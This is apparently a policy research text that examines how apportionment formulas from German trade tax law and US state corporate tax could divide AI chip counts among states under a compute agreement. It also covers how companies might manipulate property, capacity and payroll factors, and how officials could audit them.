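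A company can change the outcome by leasing out its equipment, even if it stays in the group. *Gewerbesteuerzerlegung beim Versorgungsunternehmen nach Entflechtung von Netz- und Versorgungsbetrieb (Unbundling)* (2021), a decision of Germany's federal tax court, the Bundesfinanzhof, concerned a gas company that owned a pipe network across many municipalities. Energy law required it to separate the network from the sale of gas, so from 2007 it leased the pipes to an affiliate. For 2009 the tax office at first divided the company's tax base among the municipalities with pipes, mostly by the cost of the local network and by local revenue. After an audit, it assigned the whole base to the town with the head office, where the company paid all its wages.

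The court agreed with the tax office. A company has an establishment only where it controls the equipment and uses it for its own business, and here the affiliate ran and maintained the pipes. The gas company still owned them, had a say in the network's budget and had the right to send gas through them, but this was not enough. The court compared sending gas through the pipes to handing goods to a haulier. The case shows how far a lease can move a tax base, though this was not tax avoidance, since the law had forced the separation and the company itself went to court to keep the division among the municipalities.

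Chips raise the same difficulty, because one company may own them, a second operate them and a third rent their capacity. The diffusion rule counted chips toward the owner's total, while the Bundesfinanzhof's reasoning would count them toward the operator's. If a key didn't specify which company's total to use, each company could say that the chips belonged in another's, or two governments could count the same chips through different companies. A sensible rule would count each chip once, for its operator, and make owners report whom they lease to.

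One remedy for splitting is to make the group compulsory. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages considered dividing the tax base across whole corporate groups, with or without a contract. Lawmakers would then need a new boundary, such as a minimum shareholding or holding period, and companies could plan around that too. Until 2001 Germany used a test closer to the American one. A subsidiary belonged to the group if it was financially, economically and organisationally part of the parent. Officials found economic and organisational integration harder to check than financial integration, and companies could fall into a group by accident or, with some effort, arrange to be in one.

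A compute agreement would probably work best with majority ownership as the main test, since it is easy to check, and a second test for affiliates that stay just below the majority threshold. In the example above, the second test could include any operator that the group partly owns and that sells the group more than half of its capacity. Without the ownership requirement, the test would also include independent operators with one large customer.

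### Merging, and firms with a sole purpose

A company can also manipulate the key by making the group larger. Suppose the cloud provider merges with a retailer in state D. The retailer has no AI chips but has the same payroll and sales as the provider. D now has none of the group's chips, half its payroll and half its sales. Its share is (0 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3, or 33.3%, so the key attributes 100,000 chips to it.

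The research service describes the same effect in German towns. When a profitable subsidiary with few employees joins a group, its town can lose revenue to towns where other members of the group employ many people.

The unitary test offers some protection, because officials can refuse to combine unrelated businesses. It helps less if the retailer runs its website on the provider's machines. Amazon already has both a cloud business and a huge retail business, so it would not need a merger. Officials could count only the cloud business's staff and sales, but they would then have to decide which managers, engineers and revenues belong to it, and companies would regain some of the discretion that formulas are meant to remove.

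Germany is considering a rule that avoids mixed businesses altogether. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026) would create a special formula for data centres, dividing the tax base among towns 90% by contracted grid capacity and 10% by wages. The government bill reached the Bundestag in September, according to Leersch's *Steuerreform mit Entlastung von zehn Milliarden Euro* (2026). The government reasons that data centres are highly automated, so a host town puts up with the noise, land use and demand for power and water but often gets little under a formula based on wages.

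The special key would apply only to businesses that do nothing except run data centres, as the internet industry association eco confirms in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Bundesministeriums der Finanzen für ein Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026). The large cloud providers also sell software, advertising or consumer goods, so the key would cover their data centres only if a separate company held them.

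This gives companies a reason to add a second activity, such as a canteen, so that the ordinary key applies. A town with all of an operator's grid capacity and 10% of its wages receives 91% of the tax base under the special key, but only 10% under the ordinary key. If the other wages are paid at a head office in a town with a lower tax rate, switching to the ordinary key reduces the operator's tax.

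Germany already has a similar key for wind and solar companies, also restricted to companies that do nothing else. In their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026), the Deutscher Landkreistag and the Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund, which represent German counties and municipalities, complain that companies escape that key by adding tiny or absurd lines of business, such as a larger canteen at headquarters. Some do so in consultation with the town where they have their head office. The associations expect data centre companies to do the same. They represent the towns that lose money and do not say how many companies do this, but the incentive is clear. They want the law to say "almost exclusively", which would stop this tactic but lead to disputes over how much other business is allowed.

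The bill may contain a second way out. It defines a data centre as a site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. An operator that also ran one smaller site could perhaps argue that it no longer ran only data centres.

The base of a compute key consists of chips, so the key can cover every company that operates enough of them, whatever else the company does. It therefore does not need a sole-purpose rule.

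### Chips, performance or hours

The total also needs a unit. The examples so far have assumed identical chips, but newer AI chips are several times as fast as older ones. Suppose instead that B's 120,000 chips are old, C's 30,000 are new, and each new chip does five times as much work per hour as an old one. Over a 30-day month, B's chips are in use 80% of the time and C's 60%.

| | Host state B | User state C |
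| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Capacity, in old-chip equivalents | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| Chip-hours used | 69.1 million | 13.0 million |
| Chip-hours used, weighted by performance | 69.1 million | 64.8 million |

B has four times as many chips as C but less capacity. B is ahead again if we measure work done, because C's machines are idle more of the time.

Counting chips is the simplest method and the easiest to game. A company under a limit could replace five old chips with one new one and report an 80% cut with no loss of capacity. Weighting chips by performance prevents this, but someone has to choose how to measure performance. A chip may do several times as many calculations per second if the numbers are less precise, and its memory can matter as much as its speed. The US export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a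 chip's calculating speed by the number of bits in each calculation. This partly corrects for precision but does not account for memory. Still, regulators and chipmakers already use the measure, and it depends on a chip's specifications, which an operator cannot change from month to month.

Hours of use are closer to what customers pay for, but only the operator has complete records of chip-hours. The operator could also run pointless jobs in one state to raise that state's share, or move real work elsewhere during the month of the count. Electricity use is a similar measure that is easier to meter, though it would give more weight to sites with inefficient chips and cooling. *Zerlegung der Gewerbesteuer gemäß § 33 GewStG* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobbying register by the German data centre company Yorizon, proposes dividing business tax 90% by the electricity each site uses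 and 10% by wages.

The choice of unit should depend on the purpose of the key. A limit is about what a state could do with the chips, including the idle ones, so capacity weighted by performance is the right unit. For a levy on cloud services, weighted chip-hours may be fairer, since an idle chip earns nothing. Governments should use the same unit for the total and the machine factor. If they divided total performance according to the number of chips, B would receive credit for C's faster machines.

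### What companies already report by country

Governments could start with the *country-by-country reports* that groups with revenue above €750 million file with their tax authorities. These reports cover between 5,000 and 8,000 groups, depending on the year. Each report gives the group's revenue, profit, number of employees and tangible assets in every country where it operates, and lists its companies there. That list would help officials check whether a company had left an affiliate out of the group.

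The figures themselves are less useful for a key. The reports give the number of employees but not their wages, so an engineer counts the same as a guard. They give tangible assets as a sum of money that combines chips with offices, land and vehicles. They list revenue under the country of the affiliate that books it, which may not be the customer's country. Delpeuch and colleagues had this last problem when they simulated a formula for dividing profit, so they used World Bank figures on each country's total consumption in place of sales.

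Outsiders also cannot look up a particular cloud provider, because tax authorities give the OECD only combined figures, which it publishes by pairs of countries. A compute agreement could use the same reporting system and definition of a group, but would need new entries for chips, wages and customer locations.

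## Measuring the property factor for data centres

Once governments know which companies and chips to count, they need to measure how much of a company's property is in each state. US states measure property in money, while Germany measures wind and solar plants in megawatts, and a government bill would do much the same for data centres. Companies can manipulate both measures, but in different ways.

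### Original cost and book value

The US property factor is the average value of the land, buildings and equipment that a company owns or rents and uses for its business in a state during the year, divided by the same figure for the whole company. Gandhi counted 20 states that still used such a factor in 2020. California now keeps it mainly for businesses that get more than half of their gross receipts from agriculture or extraction. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Property Factor*, a chapter of the manual for the state's tax auditors, explains how to calculate it.

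Most states value the property a company owns at original cost, before any depreciation. A machine that cost $30,000 counts as $30,000 for as long as the company owns and uses it. A few states, such as Mississippi, use book value, which is the cost minus the depreciation recorded so far. Gandhi calls the choice of method arbitrary.

The choice matters a great deal for AI chips, because they lose value quickly and each generation does more work per dollar than the last. In the previous section's example, host state B has 120,000 old chips and user state C has 30,000 new ones, and a new chip does five times as much work as an old one. Suppose the old chips cost $10,000 each four years ago, the new ones have just cost $30,000 each, and the company depreciates both evenly over five years.

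| | Host state B | User state C | B's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 120,000 | 30,000 | 80% |
| Original cost | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion | 57% |
| Capacity, in old-chip equivalents | 120,000 | 150,000 | 44% |
| Book value | $0.24 billion | $0.9 billion | 21% |

If governments care about capacity, original cost gives B too large a share and book value gives it too small a one. Book value also falls over time even if capacity stays the same. A year later, B's chips have a book value of zero, so B's share is zero too, even if every chip is still running.

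The Deutscher Landkreistag and Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund raise this problem in a proposal to divide tax on truck charging stations. They argue that depreciation would change the values every year, and that differences in purchase dates and costs would make the results random or easy to manipulate. They would measure the stations' charging power instead.

Original cost is hard to change through internal sales. If one affiliate sells chips to another at a mark-up, California still counts them at the seller's original cost. But if the buyer or the seller later leaves the group, the chips then count at the price the buyer paid. A company could therefore increase an affiliate's property figure by selling it chips at an inflated price and then removing it from the group. This would matter if the affiliate then divided its own compute among states under a separate formula.

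For certain kinds of spending, such as research, companies can choose whether to deduct the money at once or record it as part of an asset's value. In general, only spending recorded this way enters California's property factor, so two companies with the same equipment can report different amounts of property.

### Eight times the rent

A company has no purchase price for property it rents, so many states estimate its value by multiplying the annual rent by eight. According to Gandhi, the multiple comes from credit rating firms, which used it to value companies' lease obligations. Accounting standards now require companies to record leases on their balance sheets, but the states have kept the multiple.

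Valuing rented property at eight times its annual rent is accurate when a year's rent is an eighth of the price. That is plausible for an office building but much less so for chips. An owner who rented out a $30,000 chip at that rate would collect $3,750 a year and need eight years to recover the price, by which time the chip would probably be obsolete. The rent therefore has to be higher. If it is a third of the price, or $10,000 a year, the rented chip counts as $80,000, while an identical chip that the company owns counts as $30,000.

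Suppose that the hypothetical cloud provider's 300,000 chips cost $10,000 each and that it owns no other property. It sells the 120,000 chips in B to an unrelated bank and rents them back for $400 million a year, a third of their cost.

| Property in | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the sale | $1.5 billion (50%) | $1.2 billion (40%) | $0.3 billion (10%) |
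| After the sale | $1.5 billion (30%) | $3.2 billion (64%) | $0.3 billion (6%) |

B's share of the property has risen by more than half, although no chips have moved. A company could raise its property factor in B by renting there and buying elsewhere, or lower it by doing the opposite.

California's rules on rent prevent some abuses. Rent paid between members of a group does not count, because the affiliate that owns the property already includes that property at cost. A company that rents something for less than a year multiplies only the rent it has paid, so a one-month rental adds roughly a twelfth as much as a full year's. A company that sublets property as part of its business cannot subtract the rent it receives, so a cloud provider that leases servers and rents them out to customers has to count them in full.

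The boundary between rent and other charges is harder to enforce. A data centre's customers typically pay for power, cooling and maintenance as well as for space and machines, and some states exclude service charges that the owner bills separately. In those states, the property figure falls by $8 for every $1 of rent that the parties relabel as a service charge.

A compute key that counts every chip for its operator, owned or leased, avoids these problems because it ignores rent.

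### Averages over the year

The value of a company's property changes during the year, so most states average the figures for the beginning and the end. This works well enough when the change is gradual, but badly for a data centre that receives most of its chips in a single delivery.

Suppose B has 20,000 chips on 1 January and 120,000 on 31 December. The simple average is 70,000, whether the other 100,000 arrive in January or in December. California's tax authority can require monthly figures instead, and one method it accepts is to average the opening value and the twelve month-end values. The result is (20,000 + 12 × 120,000) ÷ 13, or about 112,000, if the chips arrive in January, and about 28,000 if they arrive in December.

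With only two readings a year, a company could also move chips out of B in late December and back in early January. Monthly readings would make this more expensive, because the company would have to keep the chips away longer or move them more often. Vehicles and other movable equipment present the same problem, and most states count them by the proportion of the year they spend in the state. That would be a sensible rule for chips too, since operators presumably know when they install and remove each one.

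Companies may object that they have no reliable monthly figures. When California's tax authority used quarterly averages for the Craig Corporation, the company argued that auditors had checked only its annual inventory figures. In 1987 the state's Board of Equalization ruled for the tax authority. The numerator and the denominator came from the same quarterly data, so errors were unlikely to distort the fraction. This reasoning depends on the errors being similar everywhere, so it would not apply to a company that kept good records in one state and poor ones in another.

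### Idle machines and unfinished buildings

Property can count even if nobody is using it. New Mexico's rules count property that was available for use in the business during the year, and Gandhi notes that this includes reserve and standby facilities. Property under construction generally does not count until the company puts it into use. For a building, that is usually the date it receives a temporary certificate of occupancy.

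In New Mexico, a rack of chips that stays switched off all year counts in full, while the same rack in a crate beside an unfinished hall probably does not count at all. Excluding the crated chips seems fair if governments are sharing the proceeds of a levy, but it is a poor rule for a limit on compute, because the company could postpone the certificate until after the count and install the chips soon afterwards. For a limit, officials should count chips from the day they enter the state.

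### Germany's key for wind and solar power

Germany's usual formula divides trade tax among municipalities by wages, so a village with ten wind turbines and no employees would get nothing. In 2007 the federal tax court refused to make an exception for such places because it did not consider damage to the landscape, house prices or tourism a sufficient reason. Parliament responded with a special formula for wind power from 2009 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Gewerbesteuerliche Anreize für Gemeinden zur Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren*, 2024).

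Parliament has amended the formula several times. Since a 2021 act, towns have divided the tax base of wind and solar operators 90% by installed capacity and 10% by wages. Installed capacity is the electrical power a plant can deliver when it runs as intended. If a company has all its staff in a city and all its turbines in a village, the village now gets 90% of the base and the city 10%.

The Bundesrat (2024), the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, passed a resolution welcoming the 90/10 split and asking the federal government to consider extending it to many other kinds of plant, including hydrogen stores, large electrolysers and deep geothermal plants. Parliament added energy storage later that year, with effect from 2025. The research service cites a tax commentary that warns that the builders of other large infrastructure, such as power lines, might prompt demands for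 special formulas too.

Data centres were an obvious candidate, since they too employ few people. German law allows a different division when the usual one is plainly unfair, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages thought the courts read this exception too narrowly for it to help. The courts have not accepted a site's size, or even the complete absence of wages, as a sufficient reason.

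The towns and the company can also agree on a different division, which the tax office must then follow. But the town with the head office would have to accept less money, and it has no obvious reason to do so.

### The bill on data centres

Germany's governing coalition agreed on a special formula for data centres on 2 July 2026. The finance ministry sent a draft to industry and municipal associations in August, and the federal government adopted it as a bill and sent it to the Bundesrat on 4 September. The formula, in section 29(1) no. 4 of the trade tax act, gives grid capacity a weight of 90% and wages 10%. It would first apply to the tax for 2027.

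The data centre formula is best treated as a proposal, because no final vote on the bill seems to have been reported by 2 December. According to dpa-AFX's *Steuerreform im Bundestag* (2026), the Bundestag scheduled its first debate on the bill for 8 October. The Bundesrat, whose consent the bill requires, adopted its comments on 16 October, as BISCHOFF Steuerberatung's *Änderungsvorschläge* (2026) reports. On 2 December, Rhein-Zeitung's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026) still reported that the Christian Democrat politician Thomas Jarzombek was promising towns a larger share in future.

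The government says it wants to make towns more willing to accept data centres. Its national strategy calls for many more of them, and it needs towns to provide the land. The explanatory notes justify the weights only by saying that they take account of both the head-office town and the host town. They give no calculation to support a 90/10 split over, say, 70/30. The 90/10 split already applies to wind and solar operators.

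This makes the formula a political bargain more than an estimate of where data centres earn their profits. That isn't necessarily a defect, since the government wants to secure the host towns' cooperation, but it makes the German weights weak evidence for choosing the weights in a compute key. The Deutscher Landkreistag and Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund support the formula but want the law to include a review in case host towns gain less than expected.

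The wind and data centre formulas measure different things, although they look almost identical. The wind formula uses installed capacity, which is a property of the turbine. For data centres, the bill would use the maximum power that the operator has agreed with the grid company or electricity supplier, excluding redundant capacity such as backup connections. This maximum would count even if the site was not yet using all of it. A company can reserve power before it builds a data centre, whereas a turbine has to be installed before its capacity counts.

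### Contracted, rated or installed capacity

The finance ministry's choice has divided the industry. The digital industry association Bitkom objects in *Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027* (2026) that operators can reserve capacity long before they build it. An operator may contract for 1,000 megawatts (MW) when it has built only 250 MW of data centre capacity and will not add the rest for many years. The bill would count the full 1,000 MW from the start.

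Bitkom would use the *rated IT load* instead. A 2024 EU regulation defines this as the maximum load from servers, storage and network equipment that the site's power distribution and cooling can support at the level of reliability the operator wants. The figure therefore stays the same when the operator adds or removes servers.

A third option is *installed IT capacity*, the power rating of the machines in the racks. The table applies all three measures to one site. The first two figures follow Bitkom's example, and the third is invented.

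| Measure | Main record | Capacity of the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracted grid capacity | Contract with the grid company or supplier | 1,000 MW |
| Rated IT load | Design and permit documents | 250 MW |
| Installed IT capacity | The operator's inventory | 150 MW |

The government defends contracted capacity as unambiguous, practical and objectively verifiable. The internet industry association eco agrees. It concedes that installed IT capacity might reflect a data centre's economic activity more accurately, but argues that it would take much more work to administer. The amount of equipment also varies with demand and the operator's business model, so a town's share of the tax would vary too, and neither the town nor the company could plan ahead.

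These are good objections to counting the machines in the racks, but they are much weaker against Bitkom's proposal. Rated IT load changes when the operator builds another stage or alters the power supply or cooling, not when it buys or removes a server. The proposal should also create little new paperwork. Bitkom says the figure is already in the design documents and, for new buildings and extensions, in the operator's permit application, so the town usually has it.

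The grid contract has the clear advantage that another company signs it, whereas the operator's engineers determine the rated IT load. They have little reason to exaggerate the load at present, because taxes do not depend on it. If taxes did, an operator might specify a larger cooling system on paper than it intended to run. The permit office would not be an ideal check, since it may belong to the town that gains from the higher figure.

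Rated IT load also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because a finished hall with 250 MW of power and cooling counts in full even if it has no servers. This may be acceptable for dividing local tax, as the town has already given up the land. It is poorly suited to a limit on AI compute, because empty halls cannot run AI models and a hall full of ordinary web servers cannot run them well. None of the three electrical measures distinguishes AI chips from other equipment. A compute key should therefore count the chips themselves, weighted by performance, and keep the electrical figures as a check.

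If officials had to use an electrical measure, they could borrow a rule from the municipal associations' proposal for truck charging stations. If a station had ten 1 MW charging points but a grid connection that could deliver only 6 MW at once, the associations would count 6 MW. The equivalent for a data centre would be to count the contracted capacity or the rated IT load, whichever is lower. In Bitkom's example this gives 250 MW. An operator could not raise its figure above its contracted capacity by exaggerating its rated load, or raise it by contracting for more power than the building could use.

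### The 90/10 key applied to the example

The hypothetical cloud provider is a mixed business, so the German formula would not apply to it, but its figures still illustrate how the 90/10 key works. If electrical capacity is proportional to the number of chips, each state's share is 0.9 times its share of capacity plus 0.1 times its share of payroll.

| | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
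| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity as built | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Payroll | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| **Share under the 90/10 key** | **53.0%** | **36.2%** | **10.8%** |
| Capacity with B's figure multiplied by four | 22.7% | 72.7% | 4.5% |
| **Share with B's figure multiplied by four** | **28.5%** | **65.7%** | **5.9%** |

With accurate figures, the 90/10 key attributes 108,600 chips to B, close to the 120,000 on its territory. The equal-weight key attributed only 47,000 to it. A's share hardly changes, but C loses about two-thirds of its share because the 90/10 key does not include sales.

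The lower half of the table assumes that the company has reserved four times as much power in B as it has built for, the same ratio as in Bitkom's example, and that its contracts in A and C match what it has built. Total capacity rises from 100 units to 220, of which 160 are in B. The key now attributes 197,000 chips to B, 77,000 more than are actually there.

A false figure for B also changes A's and C's shares, because the three shares always add up to 100%. A's count falls from 159,000 chips to about 85,000. If A had a limit of 100,000 chips, the company could get under it by signing an electricity contract in B. If the states were dividing $30 million from a levy, B would receive $19.7 million instead of $10.9 million, and A and C together would receive $8.8 million less.

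The size of the error follows from a short formula. If a state's true share of capacity is *p* and the company reports *k* times the true capacity there, the state's reported share is:

**reported share = kp ÷ (1 + (k − 1)p)**

For B, *p* is 0.4 and *k* is 4, which gives 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 72.7%. Exaggerating by 10% would raise B's share of capacity only from 40% to 42.3%, and its final share by about 2 percentage points. Auditors can therefore tolerate small measurement errors and should concentrate on the gap between reserved and built capacity, since reserved capacity can be several times what has been built.

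### Other ways to manipulate the factor, and how to check

A company can also raise a state's share by keeping obsolete chips there. When chips are valued at original cost, a fully depreciated chip counts as much as when it was bought, provided that it is still in use or, under a rule like New Mexico's, available for use. Suppose the cloud provider, with its 300,000 chips at $10,000 each, replaces 100,000 older ones that had also cost $10,000 each and puts the old ones on standby in C. C's property rises from $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion, and its share from 10% to 32.5%.

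The California Franchise Tax Board warns its auditors that federal depreciation schedules may omit fully depreciated property, so an auditor who relied on them could miss old chips or misjudge their age. Measuring performance instead of cost reduces the incentive to keep old chips, because they add little. Officials can also ask for serial numbers and the machines' electricity use. A key for sharing revenue could leave out chips that did no work during the year, but a limit on compute should still count them.

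Officials can detect reserved power fairly easily from electricity consumption. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that uses 1.5 million megawatt-hours in a year draws 171 MW on average. That is 17% of a 1 GW contract but 68% of a 250 MW rated load, which suggests that 250 MW is the realistic figure. A site may use little power because it has only just opened, so a low percentage justifies inspecting the building but does not prove manipulation.

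Understated capacity is harder to find, and a limit on compute gives companies a reason to understate it. If the company reported only half of its capacity in B, B's share under the 90/10 key would fall from 36.2% to 22.7%, or from 108,600 chips to about 68,000. One way to understate capacity is to generate electricity on site. A data centre with its own gas turbines could run many chips with only a small grid contract, and the bill's measure would miss most of them. The rule of taking the lower of two figures would not help, because the lower figure would be the small contract. Officials would need to add the site's own generating capacity to the contracted power before comparing the total with the rated load.

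Reports under EU energy law could supply some of the figures for such checks. Larger data centres in the EU report on their energy use under a scheme that includes the regulation from which Bitkom takes its definition. Officials could compare these reports with the operator's permit, its grid contract and its declaration for the key. An operator misstating its capacity would have to give the same false figure to several authorities, or explain why the figures differed. Operators write the reports themselves, though, and while they have little reason to falsify them now, they would have more if a tax or limit depended on the figures. The scheme also covers only the EU, so a worldwide key would need something similar elsewhere.

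The electricity figures cannot show how many AI chips a site has. To count them, officials could compare the operator's inventory with the sales records of the chipmakers, who have no direct stake in how states divide the total. Chips that pass through resellers would be harder to trace.

California's auditors also compare records that different people keep for different purposes. They accept a company's apportionment worksheets as proof only if they can match them to a reliable source, such as its financial statements or property records. They add up the property the company reports in every state and compare the sum with its worldwide total to see whether any property is missing from all of the states' figures. They can also use local property tax bills to confirm where a building or machine is.

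A compute agreement could require the same reconciliation, counted in chips instead of dollars. All the governments would need access to it, because in the levy example B gains from the inflated figure and has no financial reason to question it, while A and C lose money but have no authority to inspect a data centre in B.

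## Measuring the payroll factor

In the running example, the payroll factor reduces host state B's share by 38,000 chips, more than the sales factor does. Whether B should accept this depends on what payroll is supposed to measure.

### What payroll stands for

Tax law counts wages for two reasons, the older being that labour helps to earn the profit. Becker's *Rationalizing Formula Apportionment* (2023) cites historical research showing that early tax authorities in several countries chose factors they presumed to contribute to profit.

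The other reason is that workers use public services, and German courts rely on this one. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Zerlegung des Steuermessbetrages der Gewerbesteuer* (2025), the federal tax court sees the division of trade tax as a way to make companies pay for the costs they cause in each town. Most of those costs come from employees, for whom the town builds roads, schools and hospitals. Wages measure these costs only roughly, because they are counted where people work, and a commuter's children go to school in another town.

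The first reason also applies to a levy on cloud providers, but neither reason applies to a limit on compute, where payroll could only be a proxy for control of the machines.

### Assigning an employee to a state

Most US states that use a payroll factor follow similar rules. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Model General Allocation and Apportionment Regulations* (2017), written by an agency that the states run jointly, set out a series of tests. Officials apply them in order and stop at the first one that gives an answer:

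1. If the employee works entirely in one state, the wages count there.
2. If the employee works elsewhere only incidentally, for example on a short trip, the wages still count in the main state.
3. If the work is really spread over several states, the wages count at the employee's *base of operations*, the fairly permanent place where the employee starts work and regularly returns for instructions or supplies.
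4. If the employee has no such base in any state where he or she works, the wages count in the state from which the company directs the work, provided that the employee does some of the work there.
5. If that fails too, the wages count in the state where the employee lives, again provided that some of the work takes place there.

Suppose an engineer works from home in user state C for a team in home state A, and looks after machines in B. All the work takes place in C, so C gets the whole salary under the first test. If the engineer spends two days a week at the office in A, the third test applies and A probably gets the salary, though one could argue that the engineer's house is the base. The commission first adopted its model rules in 1973, when few people worked this way.

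A technician repairs machines in B and C, takes orders by phone from A, and has no base in B or C. The technician never works in A, so the fourth test fails and the wages count in C, where the technician lives. If the technician worked in A for one week a month, all the wages would count in A, because the tests never split a person's wages between states.

The payroll total includes wages in states that have no power to tax the company. If C stayed out of a compute agreement, its 18% of the payroll would remain in the total. With equal weights, the payroll factor alone would then leave 6% of the chips, or 18,000, unattributed.

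Payments to independent contractors generally do not count toward the payroll factor. The California Franchise Tax Board tells its auditors to use only what a company pays directly to its employees, including benefits such as housing. The Code of Maryland Regulations' *Payroll Factor* excludes contractor payments from both the state's figure and the company's total.

### Germany's wage key and data centres

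Germany's general rule divides a company's trade tax base among towns by wages alone. According to *Formula Apportionment*, by Eichfelder, Hechtner and Hundsdoerfer, the rule excludes trainees' wages and profit-based bonuses, and counts at most €50,000 a year for each employee. An engineer who earns €150,000 therefore adds no more to a town's share than a technician who earns €50,000.

Giving a data centre's town little tax is consistent with the rule's own rationale, because a site with few workers needs few school places. The federal tax court used the same reasoning when it refused to make an exception for wind turbines, since damage to the landscape or to tourism affects a town's budget only indirectly, if at all.

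This is still a poor deal for the towns. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite a 2024 opinion written for the economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia that suggested discussing a special formula like the one for wind power. The pending federal bill on data centres takes up that idea.

A key based only on wages would be even worse for B than the equal-weight key. B has 2% of the payroll, so it would be credited with 6,000 of the 300,000 chips, although 120,000 are on its territory. Contractors could widen the gap, because the operator's payroll doesn't include the wages of guards employed by a security firm or technicians employed by a maintenance firm.

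### How companies respond

When governments divide profit by wages, a tax on profit becomes partly a tax on wages. Suppose a company has a profit of €10 million and a payroll of €10 million, split evenly between a town that taxes profit at 17% and one that taxes it at 10%. It pays €1.35 million in tax. If it moves €1 million of payroll to the cheaper town, that town's share of the profit rises from 50% to 60% and the tax falls to €1.28 million. In general:

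**tax saved per euro of payroll moved = difference in tax rates × (profit ÷ payroll)**

Here that is 7 cents. With a profit of €50 million on the same payroll, it would be 35 cents. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies that earn a lot with few staff, which may well include companies that own data centres.

Riedel (2007), in *Essays on the Taxation of Multinational Firms*, tested whether German companies respond to this incentive. The data came from the trade tax returns of all German firms for 1998 and 2001, and included about 130,000 companies with sites in more than one town. For each site, Riedel calculated the gap between the local tax rate and the average rate at the company's other sites. Riedel examined whether a site's ratio of payroll to capital changed when this gap did, controlling for fixed differences between sites and for trends in each industry.

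When the gap widened by one percentage point, the ratio fell by about 1.6%, so a site with a payroll of €1 million and unchanged capital would lose about €16,000 of payroll. Riedel could link only about a fifth of the observations across the two years. Some alternative calculations gave smaller effects, not all of them statistically significant. Eichfelder and colleagues report that a later version of the study put the effect at 1.85%.

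The tax returns gave wages but not the number of employees, so Riedel could not tell whether companies had moved people or only pay. Eichfelder and colleagues had better data, from compulsory government surveys of manufacturing and mining sites with at least 20 employees. The surveys record staff, hours, wages, sales and investment separately, and the study analysed about 90,000 observations from 1997 to 2008.

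| Effect of a one-point wider tax gap, companies with two or three sites | Change at the site |
| --- | --- |
| Number of employees | no significant change |
| Hours per employee | −1.27% |
| Pay per hour | −1.09% |
| Investment | −1.04% |

Total payroll fell by 1.36% to 2.35%, depending on the calculation, which is close to Riedel's result, but jobs do not seem to have moved. Employees worked fewer hours at the more heavily taxed site, perhaps because German law makes dismissals difficult, and recorded pay fell more than hours did. Eichfelder and colleagues interpret the fall in pay per hour as a sign that companies were shifting wages on paper.

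The evidence for paper shifting is indirect, because companies might instead have cut wages to pay for the higher tax. Eichfelder and colleagues reply that hourly pay fell in the same year as the tax change, before most wages could have been renegotiated, and that the fall would have saved the companies far more than the tax cost them. This is fairly convincing, but the effect on hourly pay was not significant when they included companies with four or more sites.

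It is unclear how much of this would apply to an apportionment key used between countries. The sites in Riedel's data were on average only 91 kilometres from the company's other sites, and all were under the same labour law. Moving an engineer abroad is harder than moving one between such sites, but a company may be able to move a salary abroad on paper just as easily.

Becker shows that factors other than wages also give companies an incentive to relocate. Any formula that divides a fixed share of the base, and always gives a place more when the company does more there, will distort where companies put their activity unless every place has the same tax rate. Under a compute agreement, differences in how close states are to their limits would have the same effect as differences in tax rates.

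### Contractors, leased staff and pay on paper

To see how much a company could gain, suppose the hypothetical cloud provider has 3,000 employees:

| | Home state A | Host state B | User state C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 2,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Average pay | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Payroll | $400 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| Share of payroll | 80% | 2% | 18% |

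With equal weights, every $1 million of payroll that the company moves from one state to another takes 200 chips with it.

The company could turn employees into contractors. If 500 of A's engineers on average pay became employees of an unrelated firm but kept the same desks, A's payroll would fall to $300 million, or 75% of the total. A's count would drop from 160,000 chips to 155,000, and C's would rise from 93,000 to 97,500.

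Leasing staff from another site has much the same effect within one company. Eichfelder and colleagues describe German companies that employ people in a low-tax town and lease them to sites in high-tax towns. The leasing fee is not a wage, so the payroll counts in the low-tax town even though the work is done in a high-tax one. The company can also buy services from its low-tax site, or employ the staff through a subsidiary outside the group. *Strategic Consolidation under Formula Apportionment* (Buettner, Riedel and Runkel, 2011) uses German tax returns to test a related prediction, that companies will leave subsidiaries out of the group when tax rates differ widely.

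Often the company may not need a scheme. Head office usually pays everyone, and some people work at several sites, so the company can report their wages at whichever site suits it. Eichfelder and colleagues drew on 19 interviews with tax advisers, companies and officials, which confirmed that audits are weak. There is no official record of where each employee works. The German states carry out the audits but the towns receive the tax, so the auditors' own government gains little from correcting the division.

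Some US states have closed particular gaps. The Code of Maine Rules counts payments to staff-leasing and temporary employment firms as payroll, but not payments to independent contractors. When one affiliate pays the wages for a whole group, the Florida Administrative Code counts each salary as payroll of the affiliate that is the real employer.

American officials can also check payroll figures against a second record. The tests for assigning wages to a state come from unemployment insurance, so officials presume that the wages a company reported to a state for that insurance are the right figure for the payroll factor. A company that wanted to move a salary to another state on paper would also have to report it to that state's insurance system. A compute agreement could use social security records in a similar way, at least for states that keep good ones and are willing to share them.

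### Wages or headcount

Counting people instead of wages would remove the advantage of states with high salaries. In the example, A's share of the labour factor would fall from 80% to 66.7%, C's would rise to 30%, and B's would rise only to 3.3%. If the formula weighted its factors equally, B would gain about 1,300 chips. Under either measure, a data centre with 100 employees would add little to its state's share of the labour factor.

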